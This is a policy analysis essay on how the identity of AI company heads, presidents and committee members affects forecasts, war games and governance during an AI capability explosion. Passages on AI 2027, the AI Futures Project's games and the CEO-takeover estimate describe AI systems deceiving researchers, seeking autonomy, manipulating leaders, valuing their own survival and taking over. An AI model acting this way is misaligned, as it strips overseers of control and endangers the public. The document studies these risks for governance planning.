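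That difference may reflect Amodei's character, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic's leaders had already seen plenty of warning signs, even if none directly caused the delay. In July, the company disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei's fellow founders, who together can outvote him, might have made the same choice. The delay is reasonable evidence that who leads a company can affect whether it takes a modest precaution before something goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that one leader's caution can change when dangerous AI arrives.

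### When identity matters most

A long lead gives the leading company more freedom to choose how cautious to be. When the front-runner is barely ahead, a cautious chief executive and a reckless one may both end up near the low limit of Δ/e. A long lead lets the cautious one take nearly every precaution but doesn't force the reckless one to take any. So who runs the leading company would matter more if its own capability explosion put it far ahead of its rivals than it does now, when they are months apart.

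Secrecy also increases a leader's influence by excluding staff and officials who might object. In the race model, teams are more careful when they don't know how far their rivals have got, so secrecy between companies might reduce the pressure to cut corners. But it would also leave more to the judgement of whoever knew the secret.

Weak checks give leaders more freedom to act on their own views, both in companies and in the autocracies that Jones and Olken studied. Zuckerberg has more of this freedom than Pichai, and Xi has more than any American president.

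The decisions that matter most are those that later leaders cannot undo. If Amodei's successor thinks the training delay was a mistake, the company can speed up again, having lost a few days. But a successor who inherited models trained to obey one person might have no way to change them. Training models that way would also barely slow the company down, since a model can be just as capable whether it obeys the company's board, its chief executive or the law. The race would therefore put little pressure on anyone to choose one over another, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the character of the few people making it.

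## How do forecasts and war games change when the decision-makers are specified?

If a decision depends on the character of a few people, replacing those people should change the forecast. The size of the change depends on how much influence each person has and whether they are paying attention.

### A forecast weighted by influence and attention

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast political decisions for governments and companies since around 1980. His basic forecast, which he explains in *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009), needs three numbers for everyone who will try to affect a decision: the outcome they want, the influence they could use, and the attention they give the issue compared with everything else they have to deal with. Experts on the subject supply the numbers. The forecast is the average of the positions, weighted by influence times attention:

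forecast = Σ(position × influence × attention) / Σ(influence × attention)

Attention matters because powerful people are busy. A president has little effect on a question he never finds time for, even if he could settle it in five minutes.

Suppose four actors disagree about whether a leading AI company should pause its automated research. A position of 0 means continuing at full speed, and 100 means stopping completely. The numbers are illustrative.

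| Actor | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 20% |
| Leading company | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 36% |
| Rival company | 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 24% |
| Security agency | 50 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 20% |

Multiplying each position by its weight and adding the results gives 5,700. Dividing by the total weight of 150 gives a forecast of 38, which would be a modest slowdown. The president has the most influence but only a fifth of the weight, because he is mostly thinking about other things.

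If an accident raises the president's attention to 0.9, his weight triples to 90, and the forecast falls to 33 because he dislikes pauses. If an election then replaces him with someone whose position is 70, the forecast rises to 54. The same election would have raised it only from 38 to 48 if both presidents had been distracted. In this example, changing the president moves the forecast about twice as much when both presidents are paying attention.

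A mistake about the company would matter more early on. If its chief executive's real position were 20 instead of 60, the original forecast would drop from 38 to 24. If the company told nobody what it was doing, everyone else's attention would be zero and the forecast would be the company's own position. That would favor a pause here, since the company is the most cautious of the four, but with a reckless chief executive, secrecy would shut out everyone who might have slowed the company down.

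A forecast of 38 estimates where bargaining would end up, not a 38% chance of a pause. This kind of forecast suits questions that leave room for compromise, such as how long a pause should last. It works less well for decisions that one actor can make alone. When Anthropic postponed its training run in November 2026, it did not have to compromise with its rivals or the White House. A forecaster could represent this by setting everyone else's influence to zero, but would then need to know who decides before using the formula.

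Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds rounds of simulated bargaining, in which the actors try to move each other towards their own positions. He says it is about 90% accurate and attributes that figure to the CIA. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with an early version, wrote in 1995 that it was exactly right about twice as often as the agency's conventional analysis.

Outsiders cannot check most of this record, because Bueno de Mesquita made many of the forecasts for private clients. Critics also suspect that the forecasts owe more to the experts who supply the numbers than to the model. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues tested a range of models on more than 150 disputed points in European legislation, and simple weighted averages did at least as well as more elaborate models. This result supports the basic formula, but the European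 negotiators were governments with known votes that bargained with each other year after year under settled rules. In a capability explosion, experts would be guessing at the influence of people who had never faced such a decision, and their list of decision-makers would leave some of those people out.

### Forecasting each case separately

A forecaster who does not know who will be in charge can use conditional forecasting, which means making a separate forecast for each possibility. The overall forecast is the average of these forecasts, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

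Take the president in the example, and borrow the earlier estimate of a 28% chance that President Trump would still be in office when progress reached ten times today's pace. If the present president stays, the forecast is 33; if the successor with a position of 70 takes over, it is 54. The overall forecast is

0.28 × 33 + 0.72 × 54 = 48

But the result would not be 48 under either president, so a company that planned for 48 would be wrong whoever won. If it knew both figures, it could prepare for each and watch the election. The separate forecasts also show which news is worth following. If the president is paying attention, replacing the head of the security agency with someone 50 points more cautious would move the forecast by only seven points, a third as much as replacing the president with someone more cautious by the same amount.

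Specifying the decision-makers quickly multiplies the number of cases. Three possible leading companies, two possible presidents and two possible Chinese leaders make 12 combinations, and nobody has enough evidence to tell 12 forecasts apart. Separate cases make sense only for actors who have a lot of influence and whose possible replacements would probably disagree with them.

A conditional forecast also does not show what effect a decision-maker would have. Suppose forecasters think a pause is more likely if the government has replaced a company's chief executive. They may think so because accidents lead both to pauses and to governments replacing chief executives. In that case, replacing the chief executive without an accident might not make a pause more likely. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who had died of natural causes or in accidents, but nobody can do that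 for leaders who have not yet taken office.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to test. Only one of the possible presidents will be in office, so the forecasts for the others can't be checked. A forecaster can build a record by making many such forecasts about ordinary decisions, such as whether a particular official will grant an export licence. But a good record on ordinary decisions is weak evidence of skill at predicting decisions in an unprecedented emergency.

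### Assuming that today's actors decide

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler approach in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022). He asks what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. This assumes that today's companies and governments make the decisions, using roughly today's methods. He applied the approach to an imagined company, Magma, that expected to build transformative AI within about a year, and worked out how it might try to make its system safe.

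Specifying the decision-makers helps mainly by making the questions concrete. It is hard to say how "society" should handle a capability explosion, but fairly easy to ask what a company with a lead of a few months and a small safety team could do immediately. The assumption that most of today's leaders will still be in place is most accurate if an explosion comes within a year, which is also when it matters most, because nobody will have much time to prepare. If the explosion comes in ten years, there will be time to redo the analysis with new names.

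Karnofsky's approach is a way to find useful plans, not a prediction that today's leaders will still be in place. Someone using it in 2022 would have left out xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, and kept Joe Biden as president. Today's company heads and president are a sensible default for an explosion before the end of 2028. For a later one, forecasters should keep the company heads and add at least one case with a different president.

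### Who holds power in AI 2027

AI 2027, the best-known scenario of a capability explosion, identifies its decision-makers by position rather than by name. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its research and by September 2027 has a system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

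An employee leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The White House, which fears both the AI and the company, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after employees protest, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed.

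The scenario then splits. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The committee keeps its formal power but grants Agent-5 more autonomy each time Agent-5 asks for it. Within months, senior officials rely on Agent-5's advice for nearly everything. The AI systems hold effective power long before they kill almost everyone in 2030.

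In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and build safer systems. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five competing AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which then holds half of the world's AI computing power. The heads of the other companies agree because they get a share of control. The enlarged committee, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, decides what a superintelligent AI will do, and every member must approve any change to the rules the AI follows. Voters can remove only the president, and the vice president dismisses giving Congress control as too slow.

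Power ends up with AI systems in one ending and with a small committee in the other, depending on two votes out of ten. The scenario does not identify who cast them. It attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending.

Those two seats could strongly affect the outcome. If each of the ten members is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, and a tie lets the company continue, the chance of at least six votes to slow down is 38%. Giving two seats to people who are certain to vote for slowing down raises that chance to 64%, while giving them to people who are certain to vote against it lowers the chance to 14%. Real members would influence each other, so two determined people could matter even more. The choice of members could therefore be as important as the vote, and the White House and the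 company would make it earlier and with less publicity.

Even so, the scenario was right to leave the names out. It described events that were then more than two years away, and naming ten committee members would have added detail without adding much accuracy. But the two endings aren't equally likely just because each has a 6–4 vote, since their likelihood depends on who sits on the committee.

### The chance that a chief executive takes over

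Neither ending gives one person control of everything. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to effectively become dictator of the world at anywhere from 2% to 20%. These guesses would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups.

The estimate is conditional on AI systems not taking over. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of an AI takeover would multiply both ends of the range by 0.7, giving an overall chance of 1.4% to 14%. The tenfold range comes from disagreement among colleagues who share a model of AI progress, not from a calculation.

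The story that accompanies the estimate assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that other people cannot reliably check those goals. It also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive wants power badly enough to take it when the chance comes. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since developers who cannot check a system's goals will struggle to know whether they have instilled the right ones. For the same reason, a chief executive who tried to take power could not be sure that the AI was loyal to him and not using him, which the AI Futures Project thinks might deter some people.

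Specifying the decision-maker would change this estimate more than most, because it is an average over chief executives of unknown character at companies with unknown rules. The estimate should be lower for a company where colleagues have the votes and information to stop the chief executive, and higher for one where the chief executive controls the board. It should also be lower if several companies stay close together, because no single company could then defy the government. The project also expects a takeover by a chief executive to be less likely if making AI safe requires a slowdown that the government coordinates, because officials would be watching what happens inside the company.

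A chief executive's character is harder to judge than a company's voting rules. Nearly everyone who runs a frontier AI company has said publicly that they want AI to benefit humanity, and a person who planned to seize power would say the same. A forecaster can adjust for voting rules with some confidence, but should hesitate to move a forecast far from the average just because a chief executive seems trustworthy.

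### RAND's simulated cabinet meetings

Forecasters estimate what people in power would do. In a tabletop exercise, researchers instead watch people play decision-makers in a discussion game about an unfolding crisis. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run more of these exercises on advanced AI than anyone else who has published results. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number in the hundreds.

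*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players played the president's most senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

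The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players discussed what to recommend to the president. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world, and had begun taking over factories.

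The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a conflict with China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Whoever told the president where the attack came from would therefore have had a large effect on his decision, whatever his character.

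The players also thought the government could not analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly enough by itself. AI companies had much of the expertise, and the owners of the affected networks had much of the information. The players had a great deal of formal power and could recommend a targeted shutdown of vulnerable machines, but they did not know which machines to choose or whether the government could switch them off.

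*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from three exercises with real officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior policymakers played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded and praised, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers could not test the model independently, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting they had backed the wrong company. In the second half, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the influence they had over the first developer.

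These results support the idea that a company would have considerable effective power even after a government became involved. They appeared in three countries and in several American groups, and the players included people who have done similar jobs. But the exercises provide little evidence about which person would prevail. Rich Girven, who works on them, describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND told the American players to represent the interests of their offices without imitating anyone who had held them, and the president, who would make the decision, was not in the room.

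RAND has since run a different scenario, about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, ten times with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). Running one scenario many times makes it easier to separate the effect of a role from the effect of the person playing it. It would be even more informative to give some groups a cautious president and others a reckless one, and compare their recommendations.

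### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising covers a longer period and gives companies their own players. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game usually has four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, either one from each country or both American. Each turn represents two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort between projects, without knowing what the others are doing that turn. They can keep some choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

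The games usually ended in a race, and the team in second place often attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some teams signed agreements to slow down, but at least one of them usually cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, although many players worked or were training to work in AI development or governance, and many already knew about the safety concerns.

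This result seems to support the structural argument that a race pushes different people towards the same choice. But the question came at the very end of the game, when waiting could mean losing, and the players were not risking their own lives or anyone else's. Players did pause earlier, and this often led to better outcomes. Since the games were played, Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused real work, though neither had to give up an imminent victory. The games are better evidence that caution becomes harder towards the end of a race than that nobody would ever be cautious.

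In the games, American governments seldom nationalised a company, and very rarely used the Defense Production Act, because the companies had become too rich and influential. Instead they formed partnerships, in which the company often kept the final decision about releasing the most advanced AI while the government used its military and cyber power to protect the company. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit and plan together without being told to.

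The findings about individual leaders are weaker but more relevant here. A dice roll, adjusted for events in the game, decided each American election. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the new president often dropped earlier agreements, and other countries stopped trusting American promises. But players varied widely in how they portrayed a Republican president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The disruption may therefore reflect the players' views of Republicans rather than how a particular Republican would act.

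The games' portrayal of China has the same problem. Players portrayed its government as more predictable than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety. The facilitators write that years of such games made them more willing to accept China winning the race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They based this large change of view on how mostly European and American players imagined Chinese leaders.

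The evidence is also limited because the three facilitators designed the game, wrote the study, and shared their impressions with each other. They recorded what happened in only 17 of the 43 games. The paper mainly summarizes what these three experienced people remember, so words such as "often" and "usually" are not based on exact counts.

### Changing one leader: the AI Futures Project's games

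The AI Futures Project runs games based on the pace of progress in AI 2027. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. It had about a dozen players, whose roles included a president, a White House chief of staff, and a single representative of the entire AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler played the AI, and dice rolls determined its values. It was not malicious, but would choose its own survival over what was good for humanity.

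Two of the project's games come close to testing how much it matters which government is cautious. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the project expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, similar to the project's Plan A proposal, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it wanted to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance. The American government and the companies behaved as the organisers expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily.

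The difference came from what each government could offer. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed a deal, it had little that a confident American government wanted, and it could not persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support it because they were afraid of opposing Washington. China put resources into safety and catching up on computing power, but neither slowed the American companies.

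Two games are very weak statistical evidence. If the choice of cautious country made no difference and each game had even odds, this exact pair of results would still have a 25% chance of occurring. The players and the AI's values could also differ from one game to the next. The China game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. One of the project's leaders thought China could have played more aggressively, but nobody knows whether that would have changed the result.

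The explanation is more convincing than the results alone because it agrees with evidence from outside the game. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so a cautious American president could slow most frontier development directly. A cautious Chinese leader could slow China's companies but would have to persuade Washington to do the same. In Bueno de Mesquita's formula, the American leader would move the forecast further than a Chinese leader who held the same position and gave the issue the same attention. If the country that is ahead wants to slow down, its leader's character can be decisive. The character of the other country's leader seems to matter most when the country ahead is already willing to negotiate.

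Power also shifted to people and AI systems that a list of presidents would leave out. During a struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled its computers and who could write the standing instructions its AI systems followed. One company's systems made up about a fifth of the world's AI workforce at the start of the game and more than half at one point, so whoever wrote their instructions could direct an enormous number of AI workers. Outside the company, leaders had come to depend on AI advisers, which used the leaders' disagreements to advance the AI's own goals. That outcome partly reflects how persuasive the organisers assumed AI would be. Real systems may be less persuasive or may follow their instructions more faithfully.

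### What assigned roles cannot show

In all of these games, the designers settle who decides before play begins by choosing which roles exist and what each may do. They often also choose how fast AI improves.

| Game | What the designers fix | What the players decide | What chance or a facilitator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's American exercises | The crisis, the officials in the room, the president's absence | What to recommend | Little |
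| Intelligence Rising | The teams and the number of actions per turn | Research, alliances, secret actions | Elections, the success of attacks, whether the final AI is safe |
| AI Futures Project | The characters and the pace of AI progress | How to pursue their characters' goals | The AI's values |

If a war game gives an actor no role, repeating the game will not show that the actor matters. Intelligence Rising gave roles to large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, partly because research talent and money seemed to be concentrating there. Its designers chose Microsoft mainly for its investment in OpenAI. Start-ups appeared only as occasional surprises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups went on to lead much of the field, and they give Sam Altman's growing importance as an example of something the game could not easily capture.

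The designers had tried other roles in earlier, looser versions of the game. Teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out most governments. But because the game measured influence by the resources a team already had, the same reasoning would also have supported leaving out a small AI company in 2019.

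RAND's exercises are limited in a similar way because they are built on the assumption that the president would turn to established national security officials. A player assigned the role of defence secretary, for example, will naturally act as if the president had consulted the defence secretary. But in 1962 President Kennedy relied only partly on such officials, and chose seven of the 12 members of his crisis committee himself. President Trump might call the heads of AI companies or a former adviser such as David Sacks before any formal meeting.

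Roles also come with assumptions about power. In Intelligence Rising, an American government that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts, while a Chinese government does not. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China therefore results partly from the game's rules. It may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from Chinese and American politics, not from the 43 games.

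War games can show how power shifts even when the list of roles is fixed. In these games, officials waited for information from companies, partnerships left companies with the final say, and players fought over an AI system's instructions. Nobody had assigned those outcomes directly, although the rules made some of them more likely.

War game designers could learn more by deciding less in advance. They could give the player acting as president a telephone and a long list of people to call, then record whom the player calls and who never hears of the crisis. They could leave two seats empty and let the players decide whom to invite. They could run the same crisis several times, changing only the written description of the president. The players would still be guessing at how real leaders behave, but they would choose who takes part instead of having the designers choose for them.

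## How does knowing the decision-makers change governance choices?

People who want to make a capability explosion less dangerous have to choose an approach before they know who will make the key decisions, whereas war game designers can leave roles unassigned and see who takes them. They can strengthen company boards, train government advisers, press for laws or work towards a treaty, but their work will do little good if it doesn't influence whoever ends up making the decisions.

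### Plans for different decision-makers

A safety plan fails if it depends on people who aren't willing to carry it out. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) therefore sorts plans by how much political will each requires, which largely determines who has to act.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many states | About 10 years | Slow AI development together and invest heavily in safety |
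| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead over rivals and use it for safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on preventing misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly |
| D | A few of the company's staff | Little or none | Use a small share of the computing power for safety research and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

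In a handover, people would trust AI systems to carry on the work without close supervision. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

That makes sense if Plans C and D are much more likely than Plan A. Suppose Plan A has a 5% chance and Plan D a 40% chance. Removing all of Plan A's 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points (0.05 × 7). Lowering Plan D's risk by just one point would lower it slightly more, by 0.4 points (0.40 × 1), and would still leave plenty of Plan D's risk to reduce.

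This calculation treats political will as fixed. If campaigners could make Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely, the overall risk would fall by 0.68 points. So the main disagreement is about how easily anyone can change a government's position. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses similar categories but looks for policies that would make Plans A and B more likely. He also thinks Plan A is the least likely of the four he considers.

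The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026, compares its own versions of Plans A to D. Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), imply a takeover risk of 28% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 60% under Plan C and 75% under Plan D. Five of the scenario's authors, including Greenblatt, estimated how likely each plan is. Their ranges were 3–15% for Plan A, 8–15% for Plan B, 10–20% for Plan C and 25–50% for Plan D.

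Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, and his risk estimate for Plan A is four times Greenblatt's. The two sets of plans also differ somewhat; the project's Plan B, for example, includes sabotaging Chinese AI development. But Plan A is by far the safest in both sets of estimates, and the second set suggests it is also one of the least likely. That is a reason to prepare for Plans C and D, even for someone who would much prefer Plan A.

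Lifland's figures also suggest that moving from Plan D to Plan C, which mostly means persuading a company's leaders to spend part of their lead on safety, would cut the risk by 15 points. But identifying the most careful company and helping its leaders wouldn't be enough. According to *Ten people on the inside*, if several companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time, at least some will very likely be careless, so the few worried employees at the careless companies would still matter.

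### What is it worth to know who will decide?

To see when knowing the decision-makers is useful, suppose a company will make the key decisions with probability 0.6 and the government with probability 0.4. A donor can pay for one of three measures, each of which lowers the risk of catastrophe by some number of percentage points.

| Measure | If the company decides | If the government decides | Expected reduction |
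|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger company boards | 5 | 0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Better government advisers | 1 | 6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0 |
| Rules that bind both | 3 | 3 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.0 |

Without more information, the donor has no reason to prefer any of them. A donor who knew who would decide would pay for boards in the first case and advisers in the second, for an expected reduction of

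0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4

Knowing who decides is therefore worth 2.4 points, nearly as much as any of the measures.

Real forecasts are less reliable. If a forecast has the same probability a of being right no matter who ends up deciding, a donor who follows it can expect a reduction of 4.8a + 0.6 points. A forecast that is right 80% of the time gives a reduction of 4.4 points, and one that is right 50% of the time gives 3.0, the same as having no forecast.

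The information would be worthless if it didn't change the donor's choice. If the rules lowered the risk by 6 points in both cases, the donor should pay for them regardless. The information would also be of little use if it came too late. Reforming a board might take two years, so it wouldn't help much to learn that a company will make the key decisions if the explosion is only a month away.

The donor could also split the money between boards and advisers. If half the money has half the effect, this lowers the risk by 3 points whoever decides, the same as funding the rules. Often the first half of the money achieves more than the second, in which case splitting is better than funding any single measure. So a donor who can't tell who will decide has a good reason to support several kinds of work.

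The donor in this example needs to know only whether a company or the government will decide, not which person. That helps because observers predict which office will decide much better than they predict who will hold it. A reformer can strengthen a board without knowing who will be chief executive in 2029, and permanent advisers can serve whoever becomes president.

### One national project or several?

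Some proposals would have the US government merge the leading AI companies into a single national project. This would end the race between American companies, and in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, having fewer teams lowers the chance of disaster. The project might also lengthen its lead over China by pooling chips and researchers.

Plan B in *AI 2040* describes how this could go wrong. The president ultimately controls the merged project. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing, and the United States refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The rivalry with China moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and risking war.

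Who is in charge would also matter much more after a merger. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of having a reckless leader. With three projects, the chance that at least one leader is reckless is 27%. If one careless project is enough to lose control of AI, a single project is safer. But if the main danger is a leader who uses AI to seize power, three projects may be safer, because the other two would have comparable systems and could resist.

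Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, worries about both dangers. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues against leaving AI in the hands of "a few CEOs, or maybe one president". Marsh adds that in a race with China, leaders could more easily claim they needed exclusive access to the best models and that openness would slow the country down.

A merged project would pass to another president in January 2029, which matters even to someone who favours a merger because they trust the present administration. Because a merger would be hard to reverse, it makes sense to judge it by the worst leader who could plausibly inherit the project. That favours several projects under common safety rules, unless the race between them becomes too dangerous for any rules to contain.

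The government might merge the companies anyway. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project argues that if AI becomes the main election issue, candidates will compete to offer the simplest solution, taking over the companies. The reader also doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private firms. Opponents of a merger should therefore prepare safeguards in case one happens, such as guaranteed access for Congress and models that refuse unlawful orders.

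### Should people alert the government?

Marsh argues that officials need to understand AI much better. As of 2025, he thought only a handful of people across all three branches of government understood what was happening, and that if this continued, the companies would make the decisions by default. He proposes a two-year joint committee of Congress that could hold hearings and demand confidential information from company leaders. He also wants the executive branch to recruit experts, for example through a reserve corps it could call on in an emergency.

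Alerting officials affects both who decides and how well they decide. In the invented example, the chance that the government decides might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Better advisers would then be worth 4.0 points instead of 3.0, and stronger boards only 2.0. Anyone who warns the government should therefore also help it prepare.

Marsh accepts that more capable officials could pass bad laws or help the president take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and he thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. Events in 2026 make the drawback look larger. The Commerce Department took a leading model offline with a letter that no other department had reviewed, and the NSA has reportedly slowed the development of unreleased models. Neither was close to a coup, but both show how few officials need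 to agree for the government to intervene.

That is a reason to choose carefully whom to alert, not to stay silent. The government could eventually take control by force even without a warning, so keeping it uninformed would probably only delay its involvement and make it more hurried. Members of Congress have different values, and they turn over less abruptly than the president's staff. But Congress moves slowly, so a warning during a capability explosion would have to go to the executive branch. Early warnings should go to both, so that Congress can set limits before the president needs to use emergency powers.

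Officials also know far more than they did in 2025. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the president now has a task force on superintelligence. Officials now mainly lack timely information about research inside the companies. They would learn more from a warning that a particular company has just handed most of its research to a new model than from another general warning about AI.

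### Persuading leaders or limiting them

Anyone who can name the likely decision-makers can try to persuade them. This can work quickly, since a chief executive who becomes convinced of a danger can order a pause the same day. But the benefit may be lost when that executive leaves.

Suppose that persuading a leader to be careful lowers the risk by 4 points, but only if that person is still in charge. If a chief executive has a 73% chance of staying for three years, as assumed earlier, the expected reduction is 2.9 points. For President Trump, who had a 28% chance of being in office when progress reached ten times today's pace, it is only 1.1 points. A rule that lowered the risk by 3 points whoever was in charge would be about as good as persuading the chief executive and much better than persuading the president.

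But somebody has to enforce a rule, and a leader may be able to rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its own safety policy in February 2026. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a related objection to the regulators' veto in Amodei's November plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it.

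He has identified a real gap, but Congress could fill it. A law could let companies appeal quickly, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and prevent the president from dismissing its head over a single decision, although the courts might not allow that last protection. These measures would make the regulator's character matter less, though they wouldn't improve its judgment.

Persuading leaders is most useful for urgent decisions they can reverse, such as whether to pause a training run for two weeks. For decisions that later leaders could not undo, above all the choice of whom the models obey, limits on what leaders can do are more useful. Even if someone persuades one chief executive not to train secretly loyal models, the next could still train them in a few weeks.

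### Whom the main proposals rely on

Three detailed proposals from 2026 make different assumptions about who will act.

| Proposal | Who has to act first | Who would gain power | Main danger if they act badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Legislators and regulators | Regulators and outside auditors | A government slows every company except its favourite |
| Amodei's November plan | Congress | A federal agency and outside evaluators | The agency or the evaluators favour established companies |
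| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The leaders of the US and China | Both governments, and eventually AI systems | The deal collapses and a faster race follows |

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit a capability explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Companies would report standard measures, such as how they split spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and what share of research contributions comes from AI systems. Outside inspectors might test systems before internal deployment or work permanently inside the companies, as inspectors from America's nuclear regulator do at power plants. Governments could limit how much capabilities rise in a given period and arrange with data centres to pause particular kinds of AI research.

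Because an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want officials to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Their proposal therefore depends less than the others on who is in office. If a law required a company to report when AI systems did half of its research, the government would receive the report under any president. They also want to strengthen those who could check the government, for example by giving citizens timely access to AI systems that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. But the officials who decide when to activate the strongest measures would still have a lot of discretion.

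Amodei is more specific about who should have a veto. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A qualified agency could extend a 60-to-90-day waiting period and would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose values for those thresholds, so the agency's staff would make many of the most important choices.

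The passages that thezvi quotes would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the federal rules, so a weak federal agency would not be the only protection. But thezvi asks who would audit the companies' risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that lawmakers could define an assessment that a determined company could not game, and points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy alongside it.

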